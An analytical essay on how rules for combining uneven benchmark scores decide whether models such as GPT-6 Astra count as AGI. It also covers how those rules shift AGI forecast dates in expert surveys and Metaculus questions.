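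Zhang and Hardt point out that an average favours progress on easier tasks, because gains there take less effort. It can also hide losses on other tasks that a developer accepted to make those gains. *BenchScope* (2026) finds that, among models of similar size, a better result on one benchmark often goes with a worse result on another. The clearest case is a correlation of −0.64 between MATH, a set of competition problems, and MuSR, which tests reasoning about stories. This doesn't prove that training for one harms the other, but a developer who improved one score at the expense of the other could leave the average unchanged.

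Neither manipulation in the table changes the sixth-highest score, much as outliers have little effect on a median. The rule is weakest when a system is just below a threshold, because a small gain in one domain can then raise its level. Someone trying to raise a statistical estimate such as the ECI would gain most by targeting tests with steep slopes and little noise.

Under a maximum rule for danger, the easiest way for a developer to make a system look safer is to test it badly, for example with too little time or a poor harness. GPT-6 Astra's 37-point gap on ARC-AGI-3 shows how much ability this might hide. Testers looking for danger should therefore try to get the best performance they can from a system. Testers checking a claim to AGI should fix the set-up in advance and use questions the developer has never seen.

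## Which current models count as general under each rule

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Brockman believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted that AGI had arrived. ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI, although the model had just nearly solved its interactive games. The two sides mostly accepted the same test results but disagreed about how much uneven results can prove, and few named a rule for deciding.

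### The rules behind the September claims

Brockman has described AGI in at least three ways, each implying a different rule. In a podcast summarised in StationLM's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he predicted an AGI that would still be jagged but would have a floor covering almost any intellectual task done on a computer. That is a breadth threshold close to 100%, limited to computer work. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded just before the launch, he expected Astra or a model close to it to "cross most people's AGI threshold". This rule counts people instead of tasks, so the result depends on how demanding people are. At the briefing, according to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026), he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" that no longer triggered anything in a contract, and no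 test score could settle whether a system is AGI in that spiritual sense.

Only the first description, a minimum level of ability at almost every computer task, can be tested, and Astra probably doesn't meet it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model completes 41.4% of the jobs in AutomationBench, which involve ordinary business software. Benchmark designers look for jobs that are hard for AI, so Astra can probably complete a larger share of all computer work. But a model with that minimum ability should not fail most of the jobs in this benchmark.

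Huang's rule is harder to identify. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* notes that he made a similar claim in March, when he said an AI could run a billion-dollar company, though not Nvidia. In August he told investors that AGI was a senseless milestone and had already arrived for certain tasks. If success at certain tasks is enough, his rule is close to taking the maximum across abilities, a standard that chess computers met decades ago.

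ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The word "any" makes this a minimum rule, applied to what a system can learn instead of what it already knows. ARC Prize also supplied the best human comparison in the dispute. About 500 members of the public played its games, and for each level ARC Prize took the median number of actions among the people who finished. With OpenAI's own harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels.

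Even this result depends on the rule, since Astra passes if it must beat the median on 90% of levels but fails if it must beat it on all of them. The baseline is also slightly stricter than it sounds, because it excludes everyone who gave up on a level. ARC Prize held back for a different reason, which is that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, while much of the real world has neither. Under a rule that covers every human skill, learning such games is only one of very many skills.

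Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, applied the minimum rule more bluntly. He told Information Age he was sure Astra would fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. The test of very easy questions that Google DeepMind released in November suggests he is right, since even the later GPT-6.2 Astra made a mistake in about one family of questions in thirteen. But many eight-year-olds would probably fail too if they were marked that strictly.

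Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, doubts that anyone can judge the claim. OpenAI has also described AGI as AI that is "generally smarter than humans", and she asks which humans this means, at which tasks, and with which tools. The AGI Society similarly finds no generally accepted empirical test for AGI. It assesses Astra against a long list of proposed tests. For the first, Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, it has to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models.

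### General already, almost, or not yet

Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks concluded in their *Nature* comment that current language models count as general, and their conclusion did not depend on Astra. Their rule requires breadth but not perfection, and current language models had already met the first two of their three levels of evidence. The rule is hard to fail because it sets no percentage for breadth and no limit on the number of gaps.

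Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, puts the arrival of AGI earlier still. Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that Agüera y Arcas treats generality and level of ability as separate. On his view, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but general. This sets the depth threshold close to zero and counts only breadth. In the published profiles, GPT-4 scores above zero in six of ten domains and GPT-5 in nine. Both counts may be too low for his purpose, since results below the human median often score zero. His view is consistent, but it leaves out most of what people want to know when they ask whether AGI has arrived.

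In November, Mollick judged Claude Fable 5.2 against a definition that requires a model to match most human experts on most computer-based intellectual tasks. He concluded that it was "almost" AGI, or what he calls Jagged AGI. He objected that within many tasks, one part of the work, such as taste or judgment, fell well behind what people can do, though he does not say that the model failed most of the tasks. He therefore seems to require success on most tasks but apply something like a minimum rule within each one.

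In one of his trials, Mollick told Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would make at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sellers about park and water projects before the projects go out to bid. It then read public agendas from 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of MBA students. He stopped before a real launch, and suspected that the business would need a few hours of human work a week. Fable 5.2 therefore matched MBA students if the task is to plan a business, but probably not if the task is to run one.

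In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd checks four prominent definitions of AGI and finds that AI meets none of them. He was writing before Astra, about models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. He argues that these models were superhuman at some things but worse than almost everyone at managing anything that takes more than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom. They were also bad at navigating websites, dealing with people trying to scam them, and learning from long experience.

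Under a minimum rule, any one of these weaknesses would keep a model from counting as general. Two of Todd's four definitions are looser. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton requires AI to match people at "nearly all" cognitive tasks, and OpenAI's charter requires it to outperform them at "most economically valuable work". Todd takes the charter to mean that employers would prefer an AI for almost any job, which is a much higher standard than "most". His conclusion about the charter may still be right, but listing weaknesses doesn't establish it without an estimate of how much work they affect.

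Parts of the list are also out of date. In Fourati's figures for 2025, GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of understanding computer screens, which pulled its geometric mean below Claude Sonnet 4.5's. OpenAI reports 92.7% for Astra. A weakness that could decide a ranking had disappeared in less than a year, although finding the right button is much less demanding than managing a contractor.

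### GPT-6 Astra's results under each rule

OpenAI published dozens of results for Astra. The AGI Society picks out the seven below, all percentages. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model from July 2026, is a useful comparison because OpenAI lists its score on all seven.

| Test | Task | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | research-level mathematics | 97.6 | 73.2 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | jobs on a desktop computer | 72.6 | 70.2 |
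| ARC-AGI-3 | games with no instructions | 62.7 or 99.9 | 30.2 |
| Agents' Last Exam | work from many occupations | 59.3 | 55.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | complex jobs on a command line | 57.9 | 52.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | very hard expert questions, with tools | 57.2 | 63.6 |
| AutomationBench | jobs across business software | 41.4 | 26.9 |

Astra has two scores for ARC-AGI-3, one from the standard harness and one from OpenAI's own harness. The next table applies the rules to the seven scores, weighted equally. Its figures are illustrative calculations.

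| Rule | Astra, standard harness | Astra, OpenAI's harness | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 64 | 69 | 53 |
| Geometric mean | 62 | 67 | 50 |
| Harmonic mean | 60 | 64 | 46 |
| Median | 59 | 59 | 56 |
| Lowest score | 41 | 41 | 27 |
| Tests at 50 or above | 6 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Tests at 60 or above | 3 of 7 | 3 of 7 | 3 of 7 |

The generalised means are much closer together than they were for GPT-5's ten-domain profile, because none of these scores is near zero. Astra leads Claude Opus 5 by 11 points under the mean and by more than 14 under the minimum rule. The two models tie on the number of tests with scores of 60 or above.

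These figures are enough to compare two models on the same tests, but not to place either on a human scale. Nearly every adult would score about zero on research-level mathematics, so almost any score there is far above the human median. An experienced office worker might well score above 72.6% on the desktop jobs. Suppose the median professional completed 30% of the AutomationBench jobs and 85% of the OSWorld ones. Astra's lowest score would then be above the professional median, and its second-highest score under the standard harness would be below it. These human figures are hypothetical, but ruling out such a result would require real data on human performance.

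How a test is scored can matter as much as the rule. The OSWorld figure includes partial credit, while the AutomationBench figure appears to count only jobs Astra fully completed. On Artificial Analysis's version of AutomationBench, partial credit raised Astra's score from 41.6% to 68.5%. Using 68.5% here would raise Astra's lowest score from 41 to 57 and put four of the seven tests at 60 or above, enough for a majority.

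Scores on Agents' Last Exam may differ in a similar way. OpenAI's table gives Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, 53.6%, but The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) lists a pass rate of 30.6%, and it isn't clear why. If Astra's pass rate were also 23 points below its published score, it would be 36%, Astra's lowest result on any of the tests.

The result also depends on which tests are included. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 37.1% on GeneBench Pro, one of its science tests, and 39.0% on a cybersecurity test built from recent software flaws. Including either would lower the minimum. None of the seven tests covers hearing or memory from one session to the next.

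OpenAI also reports the best score at any effort setting, so the seven scores may not all come from the same configuration. The effort setting makes a big difference on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, where Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. In October, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that independent researchers and benchmark creators had also complained that Astra's record scores rely on heavy prompt optimisation.

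### Human-relative profiles for newer models

The two schemes that compare a model's whole profile with people's would avoid some of these problems. The latest AGI Score on Hendrycks and colleagues' project page is still GPT-5's 57%. Todd expected GPT-5.4 to score higher but strongly doubted that it would reach 100% in every domain. Google DeepMind's ten faculties would suit a minimum rule better, but half of them lacked good tests when the framework came out in March. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, both from November, therefore have no established place on either scale.

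Memory would probably be the most disputed score. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, Astra can keep notes when its context window fills up, and it can search earlier windows for details the notes left out. Brockman told Stratechery that he doesn't think it matters much whether a system uses a scratchpad or has memory built into the model, provided it learns and adapts as a user would expect. Hendrycks and colleagues treat such aids as workarounds that can hide a missing ability.

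This argument is about ten points at most under the average rule, but under the minimum rule it could decide the whole level.

### Counting tasks against professionals

The natural evidence for "most economically valuable work" is a count of the jobs on which AI matches people who do them for a living. OpenAI built a test of this kind, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026), with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied the work. The tasks call for documents, spreadsheets, presentations and the like. According to Epoch AI, an expert ranks two unlabelled pieces of work for the same task, one by the model and one by a person.

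OpenAI left GDPval out of Astra's launch results. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* called this odd because the test closely follows the company's own definition of AGI. One of the latest scores against human work is for an earlier model, GPT-5.4, which matched or beat professionals on 83% of tasks, according to AI Newspaper Today's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Scores 83% on Economic Value Test*.

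Newer models appear in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, which rates models by comparing them with each other. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1,866, on a scale that fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1,600. Under the usual formula for such ratings, this 266-point lead means that Claude Opus 5.5 would win about 82% of comparisons with DeepSeek's model. Unlike GPT-5.4's 83%, this figure doesn't measure how the model compares with people.

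The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it reported scores of 41.3% for that model and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra.

So on one test an older model is well past "most", and on the other the newest models are short of it. The main reason is probably the size of the unit. A GDPval task ends in a defined piece of work, while a freelance project may need many pieces that are all good enough and fit together. Suppose a model does each piece acceptably 83% of the time, and a project succeeds only if every piece does:

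0.83⁵ ≈ 0.39 and 0.83⁸ ≈ 0.23

A project of five pieces would succeed about 39% of the time and one of eight pieces about 23%, close to the two published scores. This is only an illustration, since the tests cover different work and the scores belong to different models, but it shows that 83% and 21% need not contradict each other. A tester could favor a pass or a fail by choosing shorter or longer tasks, without changing the threshold.

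The GDPval figure counts ties as well as wins, whereas OpenAI's charter requires outperforming people. If the 83% consisted of 48% wins and 35% ties, the model would match or outperform professionals on most tasks but outperform them on slightly fewer than half.

An overall percentage can also hide occupations in which AI does badly. The 1,320 tasks average 30 per occupation. A model could score 83% by matching professionals on every task in 33 occupations and on only a third of the tasks in the other 11. It would pass a rule that required most of all the tasks, but fail a rule that required most of the tasks in every occupation.

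The best model scored much lower on a third benchmark, at 12% (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026, *GDPx*). Kan and others at the research firm SemiAnalysis launched it on 2 November with tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. They think it is a mistake to choose tasks by their share of the economy, because the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from a few sectors that can use the best models profitably. They therefore leave out government, real estate and insurance. By 26 November GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the lead on the benchmark's 206 tasks (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*). The test may track the best models well, but its tasks were chosen for their value to AI companies, so they don't represent most work. Without scores for professionals on the same tasks, we also can't tell from the 12% whether models or professionals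 do better.

The Remote Labor Index seems to be better evidence than GDPval for whether a system meets the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. The charter requires "highly autonomous" systems, and an agent that needs someone else to divide a project into manageable tasks isn't very autonomous. On that reading, OpenAI's own Astra did not meet the definition in September, and Claude Fable 5.2 did not meet it in November. GDPval better supports the more modest claim that AI can match professionals on most well-specified office tasks. Neither test fully settles whether a system meets the charter's definition, because much economically valuable work is physical or depends on dealing with other people.

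### The verdicts

The table gives the best evidence for each rule as of early December 2026. "None" in the fourth column means the evidence shown has no adequate human baseline, so any verdict beside it is a judgment rather than a measurement.

| Rule | Standard | Best available evidence | Human baseline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | AGI Score of 100% | GPT-5 at 57%; no established score for the newest models | partial | not shown |
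| Minimum | above the median adult in all ten faculties | no full profile; mistakes on very easy questions | none | not shown, and probably no |
| Generalised mean | no agreed cut-off | Astra's seven scores: 60 to 67 | none | no verdict possible |
| Breadth, short tasks | match professionals on most office tasks | GPT-5.4 at 83% on GDPval | professionals | yes |
| Breadth, whole projects | match professionals on most projects | Fable 5.2 at 41.3%, Astra at about 21% | professionals | no |
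| Breadth within every occupation | 90th-percentile professional on 90% of tasks in each | the same project scores; none of six models met the standard Hong expects of an employee | partial | almost certainly no |
| Breadth without perfection | Chen and colleagues' first two levels | conversation, olympiad medals, PhD-level problems | informal | yes, before Astra |
| Most experts, most computer tasks | Mollick's definition | his own trials of Fable 5.2 | informal | almost |
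| Any skill, learned as efficiently as people | ARC Prize's definition | Astra beat the median on 96% of game levels | public, for games only | not shown |
| One estimated ability | the Epoch Capabilities Index has no AGI level | Astra at 169 in October | none | no verdict possible |

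## How the rule moves forecast dates

AI reaches human level at different tasks in different years, so a forecaster who names a year for AGI has to choose a rule for combining those dates. If AGI means human level at half of all tasks, it arrives on the median date. If it means 90% of tasks, it arrives much later, and if it means every task, it arrives on the date of the last one. Two forecasters who agree on the date for every task could still disagree about AGI by a decade because they use different rules.

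How far apart these dates are depends on how much the tasks differ. Suppose, as an illustration, that the dates for a long list of tasks follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ years. AI then reaches human level at a share q of the tasks at about

date = middle date + σ × z(q)

where z(q) is the number of standard deviations above the average that a share q of a bell curve falls below. For 90% of tasks z is 1.28, so a spread of 4 years means a delay of about 5 years. The date for "all tasks" has no such fixed place. A longer list gives more chances of one very late task, so the date recedes as the list grows.

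| Standard | Years after the middle date, if dates are independent | If every pair correlates at 0.5 | If every pair correlates at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of tasks | 5.1 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| All of 10 tasks | 6.2 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| All of 100 tasks | 10.0 | 7.1 | 5.0 |
| All of 1,000 tasks | 13.0 | 9.2 | 6.5 |

Real dates are unlikely to be independent, because more computing power or a better training method would bring many of them forward together. This shared variation moves all the dates by the same amount, so only the remaining variation affects the gaps between them. A correlation of ρ between the dates therefore makes every gap √(1 − ρ) times as large as it would be if the dates were independent.

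But correlation doesn't make AGI easier to date. With 1,000 independent tasks, the early and late surprises would mostly cancel out, and a forecaster who knew the average could predict the middle date to within a few months. With a correlation of 0.75, the middle date is uncertain by about 3.5 years. Forecasters would then have less reason to argue about the rule and more to argue about the pace of progress.

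A bell curve probably gives dates that are too early for the strict rules, because a few tasks may need an idea nobody has had yet. One such task could delay the date for "all tasks" indefinitely while hardly affecting the date for 90% of them.

### Straight lines from GPT-4 to GPT-5

Hendrycks and colleagues published two profiles, for GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, that show how this could work with real scores. The example below draws straight lines through these two old data points, so it is a demonstration and not a forecast.

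The AGI Score rose from 27% to 57% between them, or about 12.5 points a year. At that rate it reaches 95% in August 2028 and 100% in January 2029. Extending each domain's own line to a score of 90 gives a much wider range of dates:

| Domains at 90 or above | Date | Domain that completes the count |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | August 2025 | knowledge, mathematics, reading and writing already there |
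| 4 of 10 | April 2026 | reasoning |
| 5 of 10 | October 2026 | hearing |
| 6 of 10 | August 2028 | vision |
| 7 of 10 | August 2031 | working memory |
| 8 of 10 or more | never | |

The table stops at seven because memory storage, memory retrieval and speed did not improve from one model to the next. A rule that requires more than half of the domains gives the same forecast month as the 95% average. Requiring one more domain delays the date by three years, and requiring two more means the forecast never reaches AGI.

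The line for the average is also too optimistic, even if past rates of progress continue. Extending it means assuming that the total keeps gaining 30 points every 29 months, but 10 of the last 30 points came from mathematics and from reading and writing, where GPT-5 already had full marks. If each domain instead follows its own line and stops at 100, the average is only 73% in August 2028. It levels off at 77% in October 2032, when seven domains have reached 100 and the other three have not improved. An average of 95% therefore also needs progress in all three stalled domains, which a single line through the totals does not show.

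The depth threshold moves the forecast date about as much as the breadth threshold does. Six domains are forecast to reach a score of 50 in March 2026, 29 months before six reach 90.

The forecast of "never" is sensitive to small changes in score. If GPT-5 had scored 10 for memory storage instead of 0, the line for that domain would reach 90 in October 2044. The scoring could easily miss a gain of that size, because many of the tests award no points for results below the human median.

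### One list of tasks, several rules

An ideal test of how much the rule matters in real forecasts would have the same people forecast dates for the same tasks at the same depth, and vary only the breadth. Two surveys come fairly close.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), from the research group AI Impacts, surveyed 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023 who had recently published at leading AI venues. Respondents estimated when each of 39 tasks would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to. Each task received about 250 estimates. The paper does not turn these into dates for AGI, but its median dates for the slowest tasks can be used to derive illustrative ones.

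| Share of the 39 tasks | Years from 2023 |
|---|---|
| More than half | 10 at most |
| 90% (36 tasks) | 17 |
| 95% (38 tasks) | 22 |
| All | 27 |

Requiring all of the tasks instead of 90% of them adds ten years to the forecast, with the same respondents, task list and question. The real effect would probably be larger, because each date is uncertain and any of several late tasks could take longer than forecast. But the tasks, which range from folding laundry to writing a hit song, were not a representative sample of human work.

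The 17-year forecast comes from one physical task, installing the electrical wiring in a new house. Without that task, the forecast for 90% of the remaining tasks drops to 12 years. Some of the drop is due to rounding on a short list, but it suggests that a decision about whether to include physical work can easily be mistaken for a decision about the rule.

A forecast under the minimum rule depends on which task AI is expected to master last, and the respondents, who study AI for a living, were also badly wrong about that. They estimated that AI would take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, and 22 years to prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals. As Kahn reported, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem, in November 2026, three years after the survey. Removing both mathematics tasks brings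 the forecast for "all" forward from 27 years to 19, and the forecast for 90% from 17 to 12.

In the other survey, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (*Forecasting Transformative AI*, 2019) asked about breadth directly. They asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 how many of the tasks that humans are paid to do could be automated by AI. The median respondent thought AI could already automate 21.5% of them, and expected 40% in 5 years and 60% in 10. The median forecast gave an even chance that AI could automate 90% of the tasks in 25 years and 99% in 50.

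Respondents therefore expected the step from 90% to 99% to take as long as everything before it. A bell curve fitted to their 40% and 60% answers would put 90% at about 20 years and 99% at about 30, so they expected a much longer tail. This is probably the best evidence that the breadth threshold by itself can move a date by decades. The answers don't show which tasks respondents expected to be in the tail. If those were mostly physical, the two thresholds might be much closer together for office work.

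### Every task and every occupation

The AI Impacts survey also contains the best-known gap between two AGI forecasts, but that gap has little to do with the rule. Grace and colleagues asked about two milestones. "High-level machine intelligence" arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and "full automation of labor" arrives when machines could do the same for every occupation. The combined forecasts gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation by 2116.

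Both definitions are minimum rules, since one exception is enough to fail either. Occupations are made of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly. If anything, the date for occupations should therefore be the earlier one. Doing the parts of a job may not be the same as doing the whole job, as the results for whole freelance projects suggest. But fitting the parts together is also a task, and this distinction seems a poor explanation for a 69-year gap between the dates.

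Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Before the question about all labour, respondents had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers could be automated, and then name an occupation they expected to be among the last. Thinking of hard cases may have made them more cautious. Respondents were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption only in the question about tasks. Some may also have considered physical work only when asked about occupations, or may have answered that question by estimating when employers would adopt the machines, although both questions asked when automation would be feasible.

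*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) also found this gap in a 2016 survey of 352 researchers. Full automation was forecast to be 122 years away, again more than sixty years after the forecast date for AI that can do every task.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the raw answers from the 2023 survey. When asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance, the median respondent said 20 for tasks and 70 for occupations. Respondents who were instead asked for the chance within 20 years gave medians of 30% for tasks and 2% for occupations. Adamczewski treats the two milestones as two wordings of the same question and combines the answers, which gives a 50% chance by 2073. That date also reflects his use of the median forecaster, whereas Grace and colleagues averaged everyone's probabilities.

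His choice matters because opinion about occupations is split. Adamczewski finds one large cluster of respondents who think full automation is almost certain by the end of this century and another who think it is almost impossible. Averaging their answers has the same drawback as averaging a jagged profile, because few respondents may have believed in the resulting date, 2116.

The form of the question alone moved the forecast by 17 years. The half of respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities put an even chance of machines doing every task 17 years away, while the half who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. Many of the gaps that people attribute to definitions are no larger than that.

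The respondents also don't seem to have chosen their date for "every task" by looking for the slowest one. As a group they predicted 2047 for every task, three years before their date for the hardest of the 39. This suggests that people answer a question about "every task" with a general impression of when AI will be very good. The two dates don't strictly contradict each other, because a machine could be better than human mathematicians without having solved a famous problem.

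Comparing surveys with different definitions is harder still. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which respondents forecast when machines would collectively be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This definition requires less breadth than "every task", fixes the depth at the median worker and allows many narrow machines to pool their abilities. If respondents gave an earlier date, nobody could say which of these three differences was responsible.

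### Conditions that must all be met

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs two long-standing questions about AGI, one weaker and one stronger. The weaker one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), requires a single system that meets several conditions, each easy for a typical college-educated person. One condition is passing a Turing test of the kind that would have won a silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest.

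The stronger question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, has four conditions that at least some people can meet:

- pass a two-hour Turing test, with text, images and sound, in which the judges try to expose the machine;
- assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from instructions, when given a suitable robot body;
- answer a broad set of exam questions with at least 75% accuracy in every subject and 90% on average;
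- solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

The exam condition combines two aggregation rules, a minimum score in each subject and an average across subjects. A system that scored 100% in nearly every subject but 70% in one would fail the minimum, while a system that scored 80% in every subject would fail the average. The question as a whole uses a minimum rule, because a system must meet all four conditions.

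Requiring several conditions to be met makes the forecast date later, even if each condition looks close. Suppose each of four conditions has a 50% chance of being met by some date. If they are independent, the chance that all four are met by then is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If each date has a spread of 4 years, the chance of all four reaches 50% about 4 years later. If the same breakthrough would meet all four conditions, there is hardly any delay. But a robot that builds model cars probably needs some advances that a chatbot does not, so the conditions are unlikely to be fully correlated.

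In mid-2026 the median forecast was 3 September 2027 for the weaker question and 8 November 2030 for the stronger one, a little over three years later. The middle half of the probability for the stronger question ran from March 2028 to October 2036. By November the median in Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* had moved earlier again, to 15 April 2030.

This pair is useful because a single community answers both questions, with more than 1,800 forecasters on each. But the stronger question sets harder conditions and adds physical work, and both questions use the minimum rule. The gap between their forecast dates therefore reflects differences in the list of abilities and the depth threshold, not the effect of the rule. A third question, like the stronger one but without the robot, would help separate those two differences.

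The gap can also change while the wording stays the same. In October 2025 the medians were 17 October 2027 and June 2033, more than five and a half years apart. Over the following months the weaker date moved by about six weeks and the stronger one by about two and a half years. Forecasters now seem to expect the harder conditions to follow the easier ones more quickly than they did before.

In the summer of 2026, forecasters still put the weaker milestone a year away, even though AI was close to solving some of the most famous problems in mathematics. Part of the reason may be that someone has to show that one system meets all the conditions, and developers have little to gain from passing an old chatbot contest. The forecast date can therefore fall after AI already has the abilities that the conditions are supposed to test.

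### Why forecasters disagree by decades

One forecaster, Shane Legg, distinguishes in advance between minimal and full AGI. Minimal AGI can do what most people can typically do. According to a report on Digg, on 25 November 2026 Legg put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 above 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%. That estimate does not apply to full AGI, which requires both greater breadth and greater depth.

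Demis Hassabis, Legg's fellow co-founder at DeepMind, said in 2026 that he expected AGI within two to three years, which means by 2028 or 2029. Kanchwala reports that by AGI he meant human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. This standard is more demanding than Legg's, so the two men could agree about the pace of progress if meeting it takes a year or two longer. We can't tell from this comparison whether the definitions explain the gap between the forecasts, because the forecasters differ too.

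The AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts, provides a cleaner case by dating two milestones. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This is roughly the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AIs. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

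That is a very strict standard on both breadth and depth, but Lifland and colleagues expect AI to meet it almost immediately after a milestone in a single field, because they expect automated research to speed up everything else. In the earlier illustration, the last of 1,000 tasks came 13 years after the middle one. If progress became ten times faster from the middle date onwards, the delay would be 1.3 years. With a speed-up like this, the choice of rule would make little difference to the forecast date, at least for work done on a computer. Physical work and deployment might speed up much less, because robots still have to be built, and customers and regulators have to accept them.

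New evidence also moved the forecast much more than a change of rule would have. In August Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the group, gave a 50% chance that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029. Then METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI itself. Less than three months after Kokotajlo's forecast, everyone in the group thought the superhuman researcher was likely to arrive in 2027.

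The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts is far more cautious, even though its standard looks easier. A system must beat the 90th-percentile professional on 90% of tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The median for superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction, was 2047.

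The 2050 date excludes cases in which AGI does not arrive this century. With those cases included, the median expert's answers imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, rising to 50% in the late 2050s. The forecast is also for when a majority of the panel will agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after the system is built. The definition's requirements on cost and commercial availability could make the date slightly later still.

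None of this comes close to explaining why the panel's forecast differs from that of Lifland and colleagues. They give roughly even odds that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028, while the median expert on the panel gives a one in four chance by 2039, at best, to something less demanding. The rule should have made the panel's date earlier. The six months between the two forecasts, and METR's estimate in particular, may explain some of the difference, but most of it probably comes from disagreement about whether AI research will speed itself up and how far success on tests carries over to real work.

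Two people can make the same predictions about next year's benchmarks and still give AGI dates that are decades apart, so early dates don't simply reflect higher expectations for near-term test results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. The second group was slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant.

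More recent evidence favours the more optimistic forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public were the furthest off, while AI experts were somewhat closer. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly. This is a reason to think the older survey dates are too late, whichever rule they used, although forecasters who were right about 18 months of progress could still be wrong about when AI will be able to do the last task.

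A fairly simple survey could isolate the effect of the rule. It would give every respondent the same list of tasks, with physical and non-physical work kept apart, and ask for a date for each task at one depth threshold. Analysts could then work out the dates for half, 90% and all of the tasks from each person's answers. Grace and colleagues came close to this, but each of their respondents dated only four of the 39 tasks. Their published dates therefore can't be used to measure how strongly any one person expects progress on the tasks to be correlated, which largely determines how much the choice of rule affects the forecast.
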